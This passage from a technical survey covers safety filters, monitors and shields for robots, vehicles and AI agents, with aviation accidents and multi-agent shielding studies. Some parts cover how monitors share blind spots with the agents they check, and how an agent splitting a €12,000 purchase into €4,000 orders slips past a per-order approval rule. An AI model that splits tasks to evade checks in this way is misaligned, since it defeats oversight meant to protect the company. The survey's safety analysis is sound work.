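With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improve both channels until *p*_A and *p*_B are each 10⁻⁴, the product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵. Further work on either channel then barely reduces the total, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from what the channels share. British guidance for nuclear systems recommends that assessors never claim a *C* below 10⁻⁵.

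### Shared perception and shared models

Shared perception is probably the most important source of common-mode failure in robots and vehicles. Suppose that, in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a person, the warehouse robot's planner proposes to drive on when it should stop, and that nine out of ten of these errors happen because the perception software has missed the person. A filter that uses the same software also misses the person, so it passes all of those proposals. Even a filter with perfect logic would therefore remove only a tenth of the risk. Engineers who tested that filter separately, with correct positions as input, would find no misses.

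Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, note that perception is hard to provide without AI, so a filter with its own perception may need AI as well. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of the world model that a learned perception system builds. A filter that depends on such a model has the same weakness that led engineers to distrust the agent.

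*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a filter can safely share with the system it guards. It starts from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a learned system drives the car and a separate safety layer stops the car if the learned system misses an obstacle. The safety layer looks for obstacles by applying a conventional geometric method to data from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can prove that this method detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This result determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

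The safety layer cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may also stop for a car parked beside the road. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee as long as the lane detector and the guarded obstacle detector do not depend on each other. They also prove that the safety layer must not use the output of an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault in that stage could cause both the detector and its guard to miss an obstacle.

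They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each version of the system in each situation. When the learned system missed an obstacle in its own lane, the car crashed in every run without a safety layer and never crashed with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car hit it, but the car completed its route in only one of ten runs with the original safety layer, compared with seven of ten with the version that had lane information.

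The guarantee is narrower than these results may suggest. It holds only if the sensors work, obstacles do not move, and lane detection is correct. It also covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails alone. Bansal and colleagues count two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, but they can still share a cause of failure. In their experiment, one learned model produced both the obstacle detections and the lane estimates from the same camera and LiDAR data. An unusual road surface or strange lighting might well affect both.

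When both functions fail, the added risk is marginal according to Bansal and colleagues, but their formulas allow it to be large. As an invented example, suppose a lane fault alone makes the car's driving unsafe with probability 0.1, and a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9 if the safety layer fails to act. Suppose also that a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. If both detectors fail, the probability of unsafe driving is 0.91 without a safety layer, 0.10 with the original layer and about 0.51 with the layer that uses lane information. Engineers therefore need to know how often the two functions fail together.

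Language-model agents can share a model as well as inputs, and a model that reviews its own proposal may approve it because of the same misunderstanding that produced it. Using a different model reduces this danger but may not remove it, since developers often train models on similar text. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends different training data and software tools for components that back each other up, and advises engineers to estimate correlated failure from experiments where possible. For a filter, testers could compare how often it misses violations they planted with how often it misses violations the agent proposed unprompted. A much higher miss rate on the agent's own violations would suggest that the agent and filter share a blind spot, although it could also mean that the planted cases were too easy.

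### When the intervention does the harm

Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm or triggers a recovery, which is close to what a decision filter does. They bound the risk per unit of time by

*c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *F*_B × *P*₂).

The first half concerns missed violations and the second concerns unnecessary interventions:

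- *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of a missed violation and of an unnecessary intervention.
- *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the rates at which shared parts, such as sensors, cause each kind of failure.
- *F*_A is the rate at which the main system breaks a safety requirement.
- *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect in each respect.
- *F*_B is the rate at which the monitor intervenes unnecessarily if it is imperfect.

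In the first half, the monitor's probability of imperfection multiplies the main system's failure rate. If the main system is already fairly reliable, a modest claim for the monitor, such as *P*₁ = 10⁻³, greatly reduces the risk. The main system's failure rate does not appear in the second half, so improving the agent does not reduce the harm from unnecessary interventions. Engineers must either make the monitor extremely trustworthy in this respect (Littlewood and Rushby suggest *P*₂ = 10⁻⁶), show by testing that it would rarely intervene unnecessarily even if it were imperfect, or choose an intervention that does little damage.

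American Airlines Flight 903 is one of their examples. In May 1997, its pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls, in which the wings lose lift. A monitor checked the data from one of the aircraft's internal communication links and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that the link was faulty. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that its software met the specification would not have prevented the incident. The fault lay in the assumption that the aircraft could not roll that fast.

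The Boeing 737 MAX is a deadlier example. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Bloomfield and Rushby cite MCAS as an example of system failure.

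MCAS issued its own commands in response to a sensor rather than judging actions the pilots proposed, so it was not a decision filter. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s, not to stop pilots from doing something unacceptable. The accidents are still relevant to filters that can replace an action, because a replacement based on a false reading can be just as dangerous. A filter that could only veto actions would not have pushed the nose down, but it could have blocked the pilots' attempts to raise it.

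Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stop acting if they disagree. The F-16's ground-collision system similarly disables itself when a part it depends on fails. Disabling the filter in these cases reduces harmful interventions but also removes its protection, so it makes sense only if the pilot or agent is reasonably safe alone. The safety case depends on the agent again whenever the filter is off.

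### Does adding checkers end the problem?

If the safety of the system depends on the filter, engineers can add something to check the filter. But that checker could also be wrong, and so could any checker of the checker. Engineers can try to end this regress in several ways, each of which works for some kinds of error but not others.

One is to make the filter small enough to prove correct, which is the main argument for concentrating the burden there. Aviation guidelines already follow this logic. Littlewood and Rushby report that a system at Level A, the highest level of assurance, may consist of a main component at Level C and a monitor at Level A. The main component must still meet a substantial standard, so the monitor carries much of the burden but not all of it.

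For most practical purposes, once the filter's program logic has been proved to meet its requirements, it needs no further check. The proof checker and the compiler must still be trusted, but many other projects also use and test them. However, Littlewood and Rushby observe that critical software usually meets its written requirements, and that the faults are often in the requirements. A proof therefore gives the strongest assurance about the program logic, which is where highly assured systems are least likely to fail. The proof also rests on other assumptions, such as accurate perception and an adequate model, which need their own evidence.

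Engineers can also add a second, different filter. In the earlier example, two filters that each miss 6% of violations would together miss 0.36% if they failed independently, which would cut missed violations from 0.6 a day to 0.036. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, the number falls only to 0.3 a day. And if either filter can block an action, wrongful blocks nearly double, which raises the number of harmful ones to about 0.1 a day. A second filter that misses many of the same violations as the first may therefore bring a modest benefit while adding a noticeable share of new harm.

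The backup also has to fail differently from the primary system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, list the lack of diversity as a key factor in the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. But diverse systems need a component to coordinate them, and it can fail too. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever was judged healthier. That computer gave the right commands, but a fault in it stopped them from reaching the pumps.

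A separate device on the A340 monitored the fuel level and could issue its own warning. The warning computer discarded that warning unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms, as Littlewood and Rushby suggest. The crew declared an emergency and landed safely in Amsterdam. The device was an independent source of information, but the rule for using its warning relied on the same faulty assessment of the fuel computers' health. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem earlier with little risk of false alarms.

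Another option is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs, for example by checking the warehouse robot's brakes for wear. Musau and colleagues' filter assumes that an opposing car will keep its speed and direction for a short time, so a monitor could check whether it does. But the warning may come too late, and it helps only if the fallback action does not rely on the assumption that has just failed. The robot can slow down early if its brakes are worn, but if they have already failed, it needs a fallback that does not use them.

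Monitoring also cannot test every assumption. A second camera may reveal that the first is broken, but fog affects both. A monitor can detect a rule missing from the specification only if it has another standard for what is acceptable, and that standard also needs checking. Adding another monitor for these errors still leaves some assumption unchecked.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 hierarchy allows for this by letting a guard that uses machine learning have a guard of its own. The series should eventually end with conventionally engineered components that people can understand and assure. For the warehouse robot, the last guard might be a laser scanner that stops the robot if anything comes too close. The scanner does not have to recognise people, so it leaves no learned component to check. However, the robot also stops for pallets and open doors, much as the original safety layer in Bansal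 and colleagues' test stopped for cars in the next lane.

Whether the series can end this way depends on what the filter must prevent. A spending cap on the purchasing agent's bank account limits the loss however badly the other components perform, but it cannot establish whether the company wanted the printer. Deciding whether a user's request to "clean up" a project gave permission to delete its history requires interpreting language, which no simple device can do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify or check for general-purpose agents of this kind.

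They recommend that AI-based checkers should be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". The two requirements can conflict. Suppose one checker misses 1% of violations in general tests, but these include almost everything the monitored agent tends to get wrong. Another misses 6%, spread evenly across all kinds of violation. The second checker is less reliable in the tests but protects the system far better. Reliability is also hard to demonstrate, because engineers have no proof to rely on and would need tens of thousands of representative trials to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. For harms that only a learned checker can recognise, the safety case therefore still depends on how well the agent itself behaves and how much damage it can do.

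## Can separate filters keep a group of agents safe?

Two robots approach a junction from different aisles. Each can go or stay, and the only unacceptable outcome is a collision, which happens if both go at once. Whether "go" is acceptable for one robot therefore depends on what the other does at the same moment:

| | Robot 2 stays | Robot 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 stays | Acceptable | Acceptable |
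| Robot 1 goes | Acceptable | Collision |

Suppose each robot has its own filter, and the two filters cannot communicate. Filter 1 allows its robot a set of actions *R*₁, and filter 2 allows its robot a set *R*₂. The robots may then produce any combination of an action from *R*₁ with an action from *R*₂, which mathematicians write as *R*₁ × *R*₂. The filters prevent a collision only if

*R*₁ × *R*₂ ⊆ {(stay, stay), (go, stay), (stay, go)}.

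If both sets contain "go", the combinations include (go, go), so at least one filter must deny "go" to its robot, even when the other robot will stay. Engineers can decide in advance which robot has priority, either permanently or by giving the robots turns on a shared clock, but only one robot may go at any given moment.

Separate filters rule out more acceptable joint actions in a larger group. If ten robots meet at the junction and at most one may go, there are 11 acceptable joint actions: ten in which one robot goes and the rest stay, and one in which they all stay. Separate filters can allow at most two of these, because only one robot's filter can allow it to go.

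### One filter for the whole group

A central filter can allow all the acceptable joint actions, because it receives every agent's proposal and checks the combination. At the junction, it would change only (go, go). But every agent must send its proposal and wait for an answer before it moves, and the filter takes a lot of computation.

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. Computing a shield means checking them for every state, though checking one as it comes up may be quick. A computer that checked a million joint actions a second would need almost ten seconds per state, and ten robots on a floor of 100 squares can be in about 10²⁰ combinations of positions.

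ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built central shields for groups of agents that learn by trial and error. They computed the safe set as they would for a single agent, but treated the group as one player choosing a joint action. If the agents propose an unsafe joint action, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. The learning algorithm then penalises the agents whose actions were changed. For example, if an orange agent proposes to move into a square where a blue agent is staying, the shield makes the orange agent stay where it is and doesn't change the blue agent's action.

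They tested the shields on four small maps, each with two agents trying to reach their own targets. An agent gained 100 points for arriving and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The table gives averages after 1,000 training episodes:

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
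| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Agents with either kind of shield never collided. The central shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, perhaps because it removed dangerous actions that disrupt learning. Raising the penalty for collisions was not a good substitute for a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried it with a simpler learning algorithm, some collisions remained, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

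On these maps, they could not compute a central shield for more than two agents, so they developed factored shields. These divide the space into blocks, each with its own shield that monitors the agents inside it. To cross a border, an agent asks to leave one shield and join the next, and it moves only if both allow it. Because either shield may refuse, no other agent may enter a departing agent's square until that agent has left.

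Factored shields made it possible to protect four agents in a navigation task. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times over 20,000 training episodes in one layout and about 14,419 times in another. With shields, they never collided, and their reward was similar in the first layout but lower in the second.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the policies learned with factored shields as similar in quality to those learned with a central one. On the MIT map, however, agents with factored shields earned only about half as much reward. The researchers suggest that agents sometimes lose time when they switch shields. This hardly explains the gap on that map, where agents averaged 30 steps with factored shields and 28 with the central one.

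The saving in computation also depends on the agents being spread out. If all ten robots gather in one block, its shield must check as many joint actions as a central shield would. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* describes *dynamic shielding*, which replaces the fixed blocks with shields that merge when agents come close and split when they separate. The abstract claims formal safety guarantees. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that a closely related method looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it cannot guarantee safety beyond them.

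### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for communication while the agents act. Their algorithm takes a finished central shield and splits it into one local shield per agent. For each state, it picks one safe joint action and then tries to add individual actions one at a time. At the junction it might work as follows:

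1. It starts with (stay, stay).
2. It tries to let robot 1 go. The only new combination is (go, stay), which is safe, so it keeps the addition.
3. It tries to let robot 2 go. The new combinations are (stay, go) and (go, go). The second is a collision, so it rejects the addition.

Robot 1 may now go or stay, and robot 2 must stay. Melcer and colleagues call this giving one agent the "right of way". If the algorithm had considered robot 2 first, robot 2 would have had the right of way. The order is arbitrary, so the algorithm can shuffle it to avoid making the same robot give way everywhere.

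Each local shield must also keep track of the central shield's state without information about what the other agents did, which can be impossible. Suppose two agents each control a valve, and both can observe only the flow of water. If water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, neither agent can tell whether the other's valve is closed or open but dry. The agents then could not follow a rule about how long the valves have been open. The algorithm therefore also rejects any addition that would leave a local shield unable to determine the next state.

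Melcer and colleagues prove that the local shields together enforce every rule that the central shield enforces. The algorithm always finds a solution because it can fall back on a single safe joint action for each state, which leaves the agents no choice. If all the agents observe the same safety-relevant information, separate filters can therefore keep a group as safe as a central filter can, but they give the agents less freedom of action. Robots lose little freedom in a large warehouse where they rarely meet, but a great deal if ten of them crowd around one junction.

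In several tasks, agents with local shields performed about as well as agents with the central shield. In a later summary, Melcer (2024) reports that shielded agents in simulated grids had no collisions during training or evaluation, while unshielded agents had thousands during training. One of the tasks gave the agents momentum, so they could not stop immediately.

### Guarantees in a fixed order

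Splitting a central shield still requires computing it first, and that computation scales badly. Brorholt and colleagues avoid it by computing each agent's shield from only the quantities that agent observes.

Naively projecting the specification onto each agent is an unsound way to build separate filters, because it treats an observation as safe if it fits at least one acceptable state of the whole system. Suppose that two robots share a junction, and each observes only whether it is itself in the junction. Each filter permits "go" because its robot may be in the junction when the other is outside. The robots then collide, because they cannot both be in the junction while the other is outside.

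In symbols, let *φ* be the set of acceptable states and prjᵢ(*s*) what agent *i* observes in state *s*. The two ways to project *φ* are:

- naive: {*o* : prjᵢ(*s*) = *o* for some *s* ∈ *φ*}
- restricted: {*o* : every *s* with prjᵢ(*s*) = *o* is in *φ*}

Brorholt and colleagues prove that local shields based on the restricted projection are sound. But at the junction, these shields would keep both robots out permanently, because a robot that enters cannot rule out that the other is inside. In many systems, no local shield of this kind exists.

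The main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives unpredictably, and an agent controls each of the other nine. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars collide, both are damaged and stop. An agent in the middle of the line cannot guarantee that its gap stays within these limits, because the car behind may hit it and leave it unable to move.

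The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one agent's guarantee serves as another's assumption. The rear car has nothing behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap without assuming anything. The second car's shield assumes that the rear car keeps this guarantee, the third car's shield relies on the first two, and so on up the line. In general, agent *i* must guarantee its own property *φ*ᵢ on the assumption that

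*φ*₁ ∩ *φ*₂ ∩ … ∩ *φ*ᵢ₋₁

holds. If every agent meets this requirement, all the properties hold together.

The fixed order prevents circular arguments. At the junction, filter 1 might permit "go" on the assumption that robot 2 will avoid any collision, while filter 2 permits "go" on the same assumption about robot 1. Each argument looks sound alone, but together they permit a crash. With an ordered rule, robot 2 must guarantee to stay out before robot 1 can rely on that guarantee and go, which again gives robot 1 fixed priority. The method gains more in the line of cars, where the guarantees add almost no restrictions because each driver has to avoid the car ahead anyway.

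Separate shields took much less time to compute than a central one. After 12 hours, the program had completed less than 3% of a central shield for just three cars. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate ones took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine cars.

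Brorholt and colleagues scored the agents by adding up all the gaps between cars over 100 seconds, so a lower total means the cars stayed closer together. Shielded agents that learned one after another reached a total of 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres if the program adds the gaps once a second. The researchers observed no safety violations. They also trained agents without shields, using MAPPO, a standard algorithm, and a penalty for violations. The best unshielded total was 16,854, or about 19 metres, but those cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. Other unshielded runs often had totals above 100,000, mainly because of the penalties. The shielded agents therefore performed somewhat worse than the best unsafe policy, but their results were much more consistent.

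The second test was a simulated chemical plant with ten tanks. Each agent observed the volume in its own tank and a shared timer, and could open or close the pipes that fed the tank. No tank was allowed to overflow, and the last two were not allowed to run dry because they supplied the customers. One of those two had an outside supplier that could not meet the highest possible demand, so its agent could not guarantee on its own that the tank would not run dry. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required this guarantee from every agent, although the original specification required it only for the last two tanks. Computing the shields took less than a second. The lowest cost with shielded agents was 172, compared with 291 for unshielded agents and 292 for a single shielded policy that controlled the whole plant.

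The method requires ordering the agents so that none depends on a later one, and someone has to write the guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues call finding these guarantees "an art". The choice was fairly natural in both of their examples, but a group of office agents that share files, budgets and customers may have no obvious order.

### When agents observe different things

Real agents often lack a shared view. One robot may see a person whom another cannot. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) shows how this affects which agent should give way. In its example, two agents each choose between actions *a*₀ and *a*₁. They must choose the same action in one situation and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the situations apart.

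If the shield fixes agent 1's action at *a*₀, agent 2 has to match it in one situation and differ from it in the other, but it doesn't know which situation it is in. If the shield fixes agent 2's action at *a*₀ instead, agent 1 can adjust. The agent with better information should therefore be the one that adapts.

In a larger system, the designer would have to make such choices for every state, and a poor choice in one state can leave an agent without a safe action in another. Melcer and colleagues encode the choices as constraints on true-or-false variables and give them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying every constraint. The general problem is undecidable, which means no program can always finish with the right answer. Their program always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure when a suitable set of shields exists.

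Those local shields decide from the current observation alone. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives local shields memory. The designer describes acceptable behaviour for the whole group as a process, for example a sequence of sets of states through which the group should pass. A program compiles this description into a global shield and then into local ones. Each local shield tracks every state the group might be in, given what its agent has observed so far, and permits only actions acceptable in all of them.

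Memory can partly make up for what agents cannot observe. Yang and Yoshida describe two agents that must get past each other on a small grid but observe nothing useful. A shield that depends only on the current observation cannot help, because the observation never changes. Their shields instead count steps and move the agents through a sequence of positions written by the designer. A separate probability calculation confirmed that no collision could occur from the given start.

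They also tested agents that chose at random from their permitted actions. Two or three agents moved around a grid of 16 squares, 9 of them obstacles, which left only seven free. The "cautious" shield treats all safe situations alike, while the "permissive" one distinguishes as many situations as the agents' observations allow.

| Agents | Range of sight | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reached their targets |
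|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not applicable | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 square | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 square | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | None | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | Not applicable | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 square | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 squares | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield often made agents stay still, which prevented collisions but also kept them from reaching their targets. With the permissive shield, two agents that could see one square reached their targets far more often than unshielded ones, which usually collided first.

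A "shield failure" means that a local shield found no action it could guarantee to be safe. Yang and Yoshida count this separately from a collision, so the column of zero collisions makes the three-agent results look safer than they are. With one square of sight, the shields failed in 41.4% of runs. A real robot would still have to do something at that point, and even standing still could leave it in another robot's path. Adding a second square of sight reduced failures to 2.2%.

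### Contracts that learning can choose between

In most of these designs, before the agents learn their task, a person or program decides which one gives way. That decision can turn out badly. For example, if robot 2 usually carries urgent orders, giving robot 1 the right of way will slow deliveries. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore describes a method that prepares several safe arrangements in advance and uses the agents' rewards to choose among them.

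Each arrangement is a contract, which gives every agent a rule of its own to obey. At the junction, one contract might require robot 2 always to stay, which leaves robot 1 free to go. Another might require the reverse. A program certifies a contract if it meets two conditions:

- If every agent obeys its own rule, the group obeys the overall safety rule.
- From the starting state onwards, each agent always has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions keeps all the agents within their rules.

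To check the second condition, the program adapts the procedure for computing a single agent's safe set. It starts with *W*₀, the set of all states, and repeatedly computes

*W*ₖ₊₁ = {*x* : no rule is broken in *x*, and there are non-empty sets *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ such that Post(*x*, *a*) ⊆ *W*ₖ for every *a* ∈ *R*₁ × … × *R*ₙ}.

Here *x* describes the environment and how far each rule has progressed, and Post(*x*, *a*) contains the states that may follow joint action *a*. The final set contains the states from which local filters can keep the contract. Unlike a central shield, the program must approve a whole block of action combinations at once, because the agents will choose independently.

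The agents' rules may rely on one another in a circle, which Brorholt and colleagues ruled out. Such circular reliance is sound here because the program tests all the rules together. The circular argument that lets both robots into the junction would fail the test, since their permitted actions would include (go, go).

The benefit is clearest in a task called Pressure Plate. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary local shield must allow for a holder walking away, so it keeps the runner from going through the doors. The contract forbids either holder to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

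The agents train under one contract for a block of several episodes, and the program records the team's reward. Once it has tried every contract, the program adds each one's recent average reward to a bonus for contracts it has not tried much lately, and chooses the contract with the highest total. It includes the bonus because agents improve as they train, so a contract that gave poor results early on may do better later. The program switches contracts only between episodes, since a switch partway through could leave the agents in a state that the new contract does not cover.

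Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with two or three learning agents, including a warehouse, a railway and a small version of the line of cars. In three of them, ordinary local shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule without blocking the task or leaving an agent with no permitted action. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary local shields, and nearly as much as a shielded central controller. Each result comes from only three training runs. The certified shields are designed so that no violation can occur if the model is accurate.

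The tests give weaker evidence for learning to choose between contracts than for the contracts themselves. In Pressure Plate, the program certified only one of two contracts, so the agents had no choice to learn. In a food-gathering task, it certified 390 of 4,097. Certification must also cover the states of the whole group, so it has the same scaling problem as a central shield. Brorholt and colleagues protected nine cars in seconds, while the contract experiments used a version of the task with only two controlled cars.

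### Designing the interaction so that local checks suffice

Engineers can sometimes change how the agents interact instead of computing better permissions for the existing interaction. A protocol filter checks each message its agent sends or receives against an agreed protocol, which specifies who may send what and in which order. If the protocol is designed well, each filter can decide using only its own agent's messages and position.

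At the junction, the robots could share a digital token. One robot holds it at the start, and each filter enforces these rules:

- The robot may enter the junction only while it holds the token.
- The robot may pass on the token only if it holds it and is outside the junction.
- After passing on the token, the robot no longer holds it.

These rules prevent a collision. A robot needs the token to enter and cannot give it away until it has left, so any robot inside the junction must be holding it. Only one token exists, so two robots are never inside together. The argument is the same for ten robots as for two, and no one has to compute millions of joint actions.

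Unlike a fixed priority, the token gives every robot a turn, but the robots must communicate and they lose time waiting for the token. The proof also assumes that messages arrive at most once. If the network delivers the same message twice, two robots may both act as if they hold the token, so each filter should number the messages it sends and reject any message whose number it has already received. If a message gets lost, no robot holds the token and they all wait.

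The company with two purchasing agents and a joint budget of €8,000 has a similar choice. It can give each agent a separate limit of €4,000, which prevents overspending without communication. But neither agent can then place a €4,500 order, even if the other buys nothing all month. Alternatively, each filter can require a reservation from a shared ledger before it passes an order. If each agent requests €4,500, the ledger deducts the first amount before confirming that reservation, which leaves €3,500, and refuses the second request. The ledger is a central component, but it only has to track one number and handle one request at a time.

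Protocols work best when the danger comes from a resource that agents can divide or take turns using, such as a junction, a budget or a file. They are harder to apply when the harm depends on the combined meaning of the agents' actions. A protocol can ensure that two agents never edit a contract at the same time, but it gives neither filter a way to check whether the edits contradict each other.

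### What each filter needs from the other agents

Each design replaces some of the missing coordination with an assumption about the rest of the group:

| Design | What the agents must share or observe | What the other agents must do |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield | Every proposal, before anyone acts | Carry out the shield's corrections |
| Factored shields | Proposals within each block and at its borders | Obey the shield of whichever block they are in |
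| Split central shield | The same safety-relevant observations | Stay within their own permitted actions |
| Ordered guarantees | Each agent's own observations | Keep the guarantees that later agents rely on |
| Shields with memory | Each agent's history of observations | Start from an expected state and obey their own shields |
| Certified contracts | Which contract is in force, and enough to work out one's own permitted actions | Obey their rules in that contract |
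| Token protocol | Reliable messages | Enter the junction only with the token |

All of these shields also need a model of the environment. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis show how to learn shields without a model or a written specification, but only for cooperative agents that can observe the whole state.

Suppose now that robot 2 has no filter. If robot 1 has the right of way, its filter permits "go" because robot 2 is supposed to stay. If robot 2 goes anyway, they collide, even though robot 1's filter applied its rules correctly. If robot 2 has the right of way, robot 1 waits and the junction stays safe, as long as robot 1 can wait where robot 2 will not hit it. Engineers who cannot put a filter on one agent should therefore make the others give way to it.

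Separate filters can keep a group safe only if their model covers what any agent without a filter might do. In Brorholt and colleagues' line of cars, the front car has no filter and accelerates or brakes at random. The car behind can still stay safe because its filter accounts for every move the front car can make in the model. But the model limits the front car's braking to 2 metres per second squared. If a real car braked harder, the gap that the filter permits could be too short.

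An unfiltered car in the middle of the line could cause more damage. If it hits the car ahead, that car stops and can no longer keep its own gap. The next car's shield guarantee depended on that gap, so it fails too, and the guarantees for all the cars further up the line may also fail. In Pressure Plate, a holder without a filter could step off its plate and trap the runner behind a closed door. The token protocol also fails if a robot enters the junction without the token.

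Giving way also fails when several agents have no filter. If two unfiltered robots drive into the junction together, a third robot's filter can keep that robot out of the way but cannot stop the other two from colliding.

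## Why can a group of agents cause harm when every filter works as specified?

A filter's specification usually describes what one agent may do, but harm can depend on what several agents do together. In the previous section, someone designed the filters as a set or checked that their permissions were compatible. Companies more often add agents one at a time, each with a filter that its developers tested separately. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system.

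### Totals and split tasks

Suppose ten agents share a budget of 100, and each has a filter that allows it to spend up to 20. All ten filters can work perfectly while the agents spend 200. If agent *i* spends *x*ᵢ and its filter allows at most *c*ᵢ, the filters together guarantee only that

*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ.

They keep the group within its budget only if the limits on the right add up to no more than the budget. Limits of 10 each would do this but would be as inflexible as separate limits were for the two purchasing agents.

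A shared ledger like the one for those two agents is more flexible, but it has to reserve the money for each payment. If it only reported the balance, all ten filters could read 100 before any agent had paid, and each would allow its agent to spend 20.

Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each call helps an agent with its own task, and no task rewards saving calls, so the team uses up the allowance well before it resets. Work then stalls for every agent, even those that made few calls. The report also cites GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

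Splitting a task can also hide a violation. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any purchase above €5,000, and a coordinating agent needs a €12,000 server. It asks three other agents to buy €4,000 of parts each, and all three orders pass the filter. The coordinating agent may not have been trying to evade the rule, since its job is to divide up work. Private data can leak in the same way. If one agent releases patients' ages and postcodes, another their treatment dates and a third their occupations, none of the files names anyone, but together they may identify a patient.

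Dantas and colleagues found that run-time monitoring provides guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. A filter with a complete record of its own agent's actions would still miss the server purchase, because the three orders are in three different records. The company could attach the coordinating agent's original request to every order and apply the €5,000 limit to the total for that request. The data leak is harder to prevent, because the filters would also need a record of what each recipient already holds.

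Some harms cannot be detected by checking a total. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These algorithms were not language models, but a filter would face the same problem with agents that are, because each price is acceptable by itself. Detecting the pattern requires comparing the sellers' prices over time, and even then prices may have risen together for an innocent reason, such as higher oil prices.

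### Filters that bring each other to a standstill

Two filters can prevent a collision and also prevent either robot from reaching its destination. Suppose two warehouse robots meet head-on. Each planner proposes driving straight ahead at 1 metre per second, and each filter uses a control barrier function to change the proposal as little as possible. The robots' centres must stay at least 1 metre apart, so the filters use *h* = *D* − 1, where *D* is the distance between them. If *α*(*h*) = *h*, the robots may approach each other at a combined speed of at most *D* − 1. Each filter takes half of this limit, so each robot's speed towards the other must satisfy

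*v* ≤ (*D* − 1)/2.

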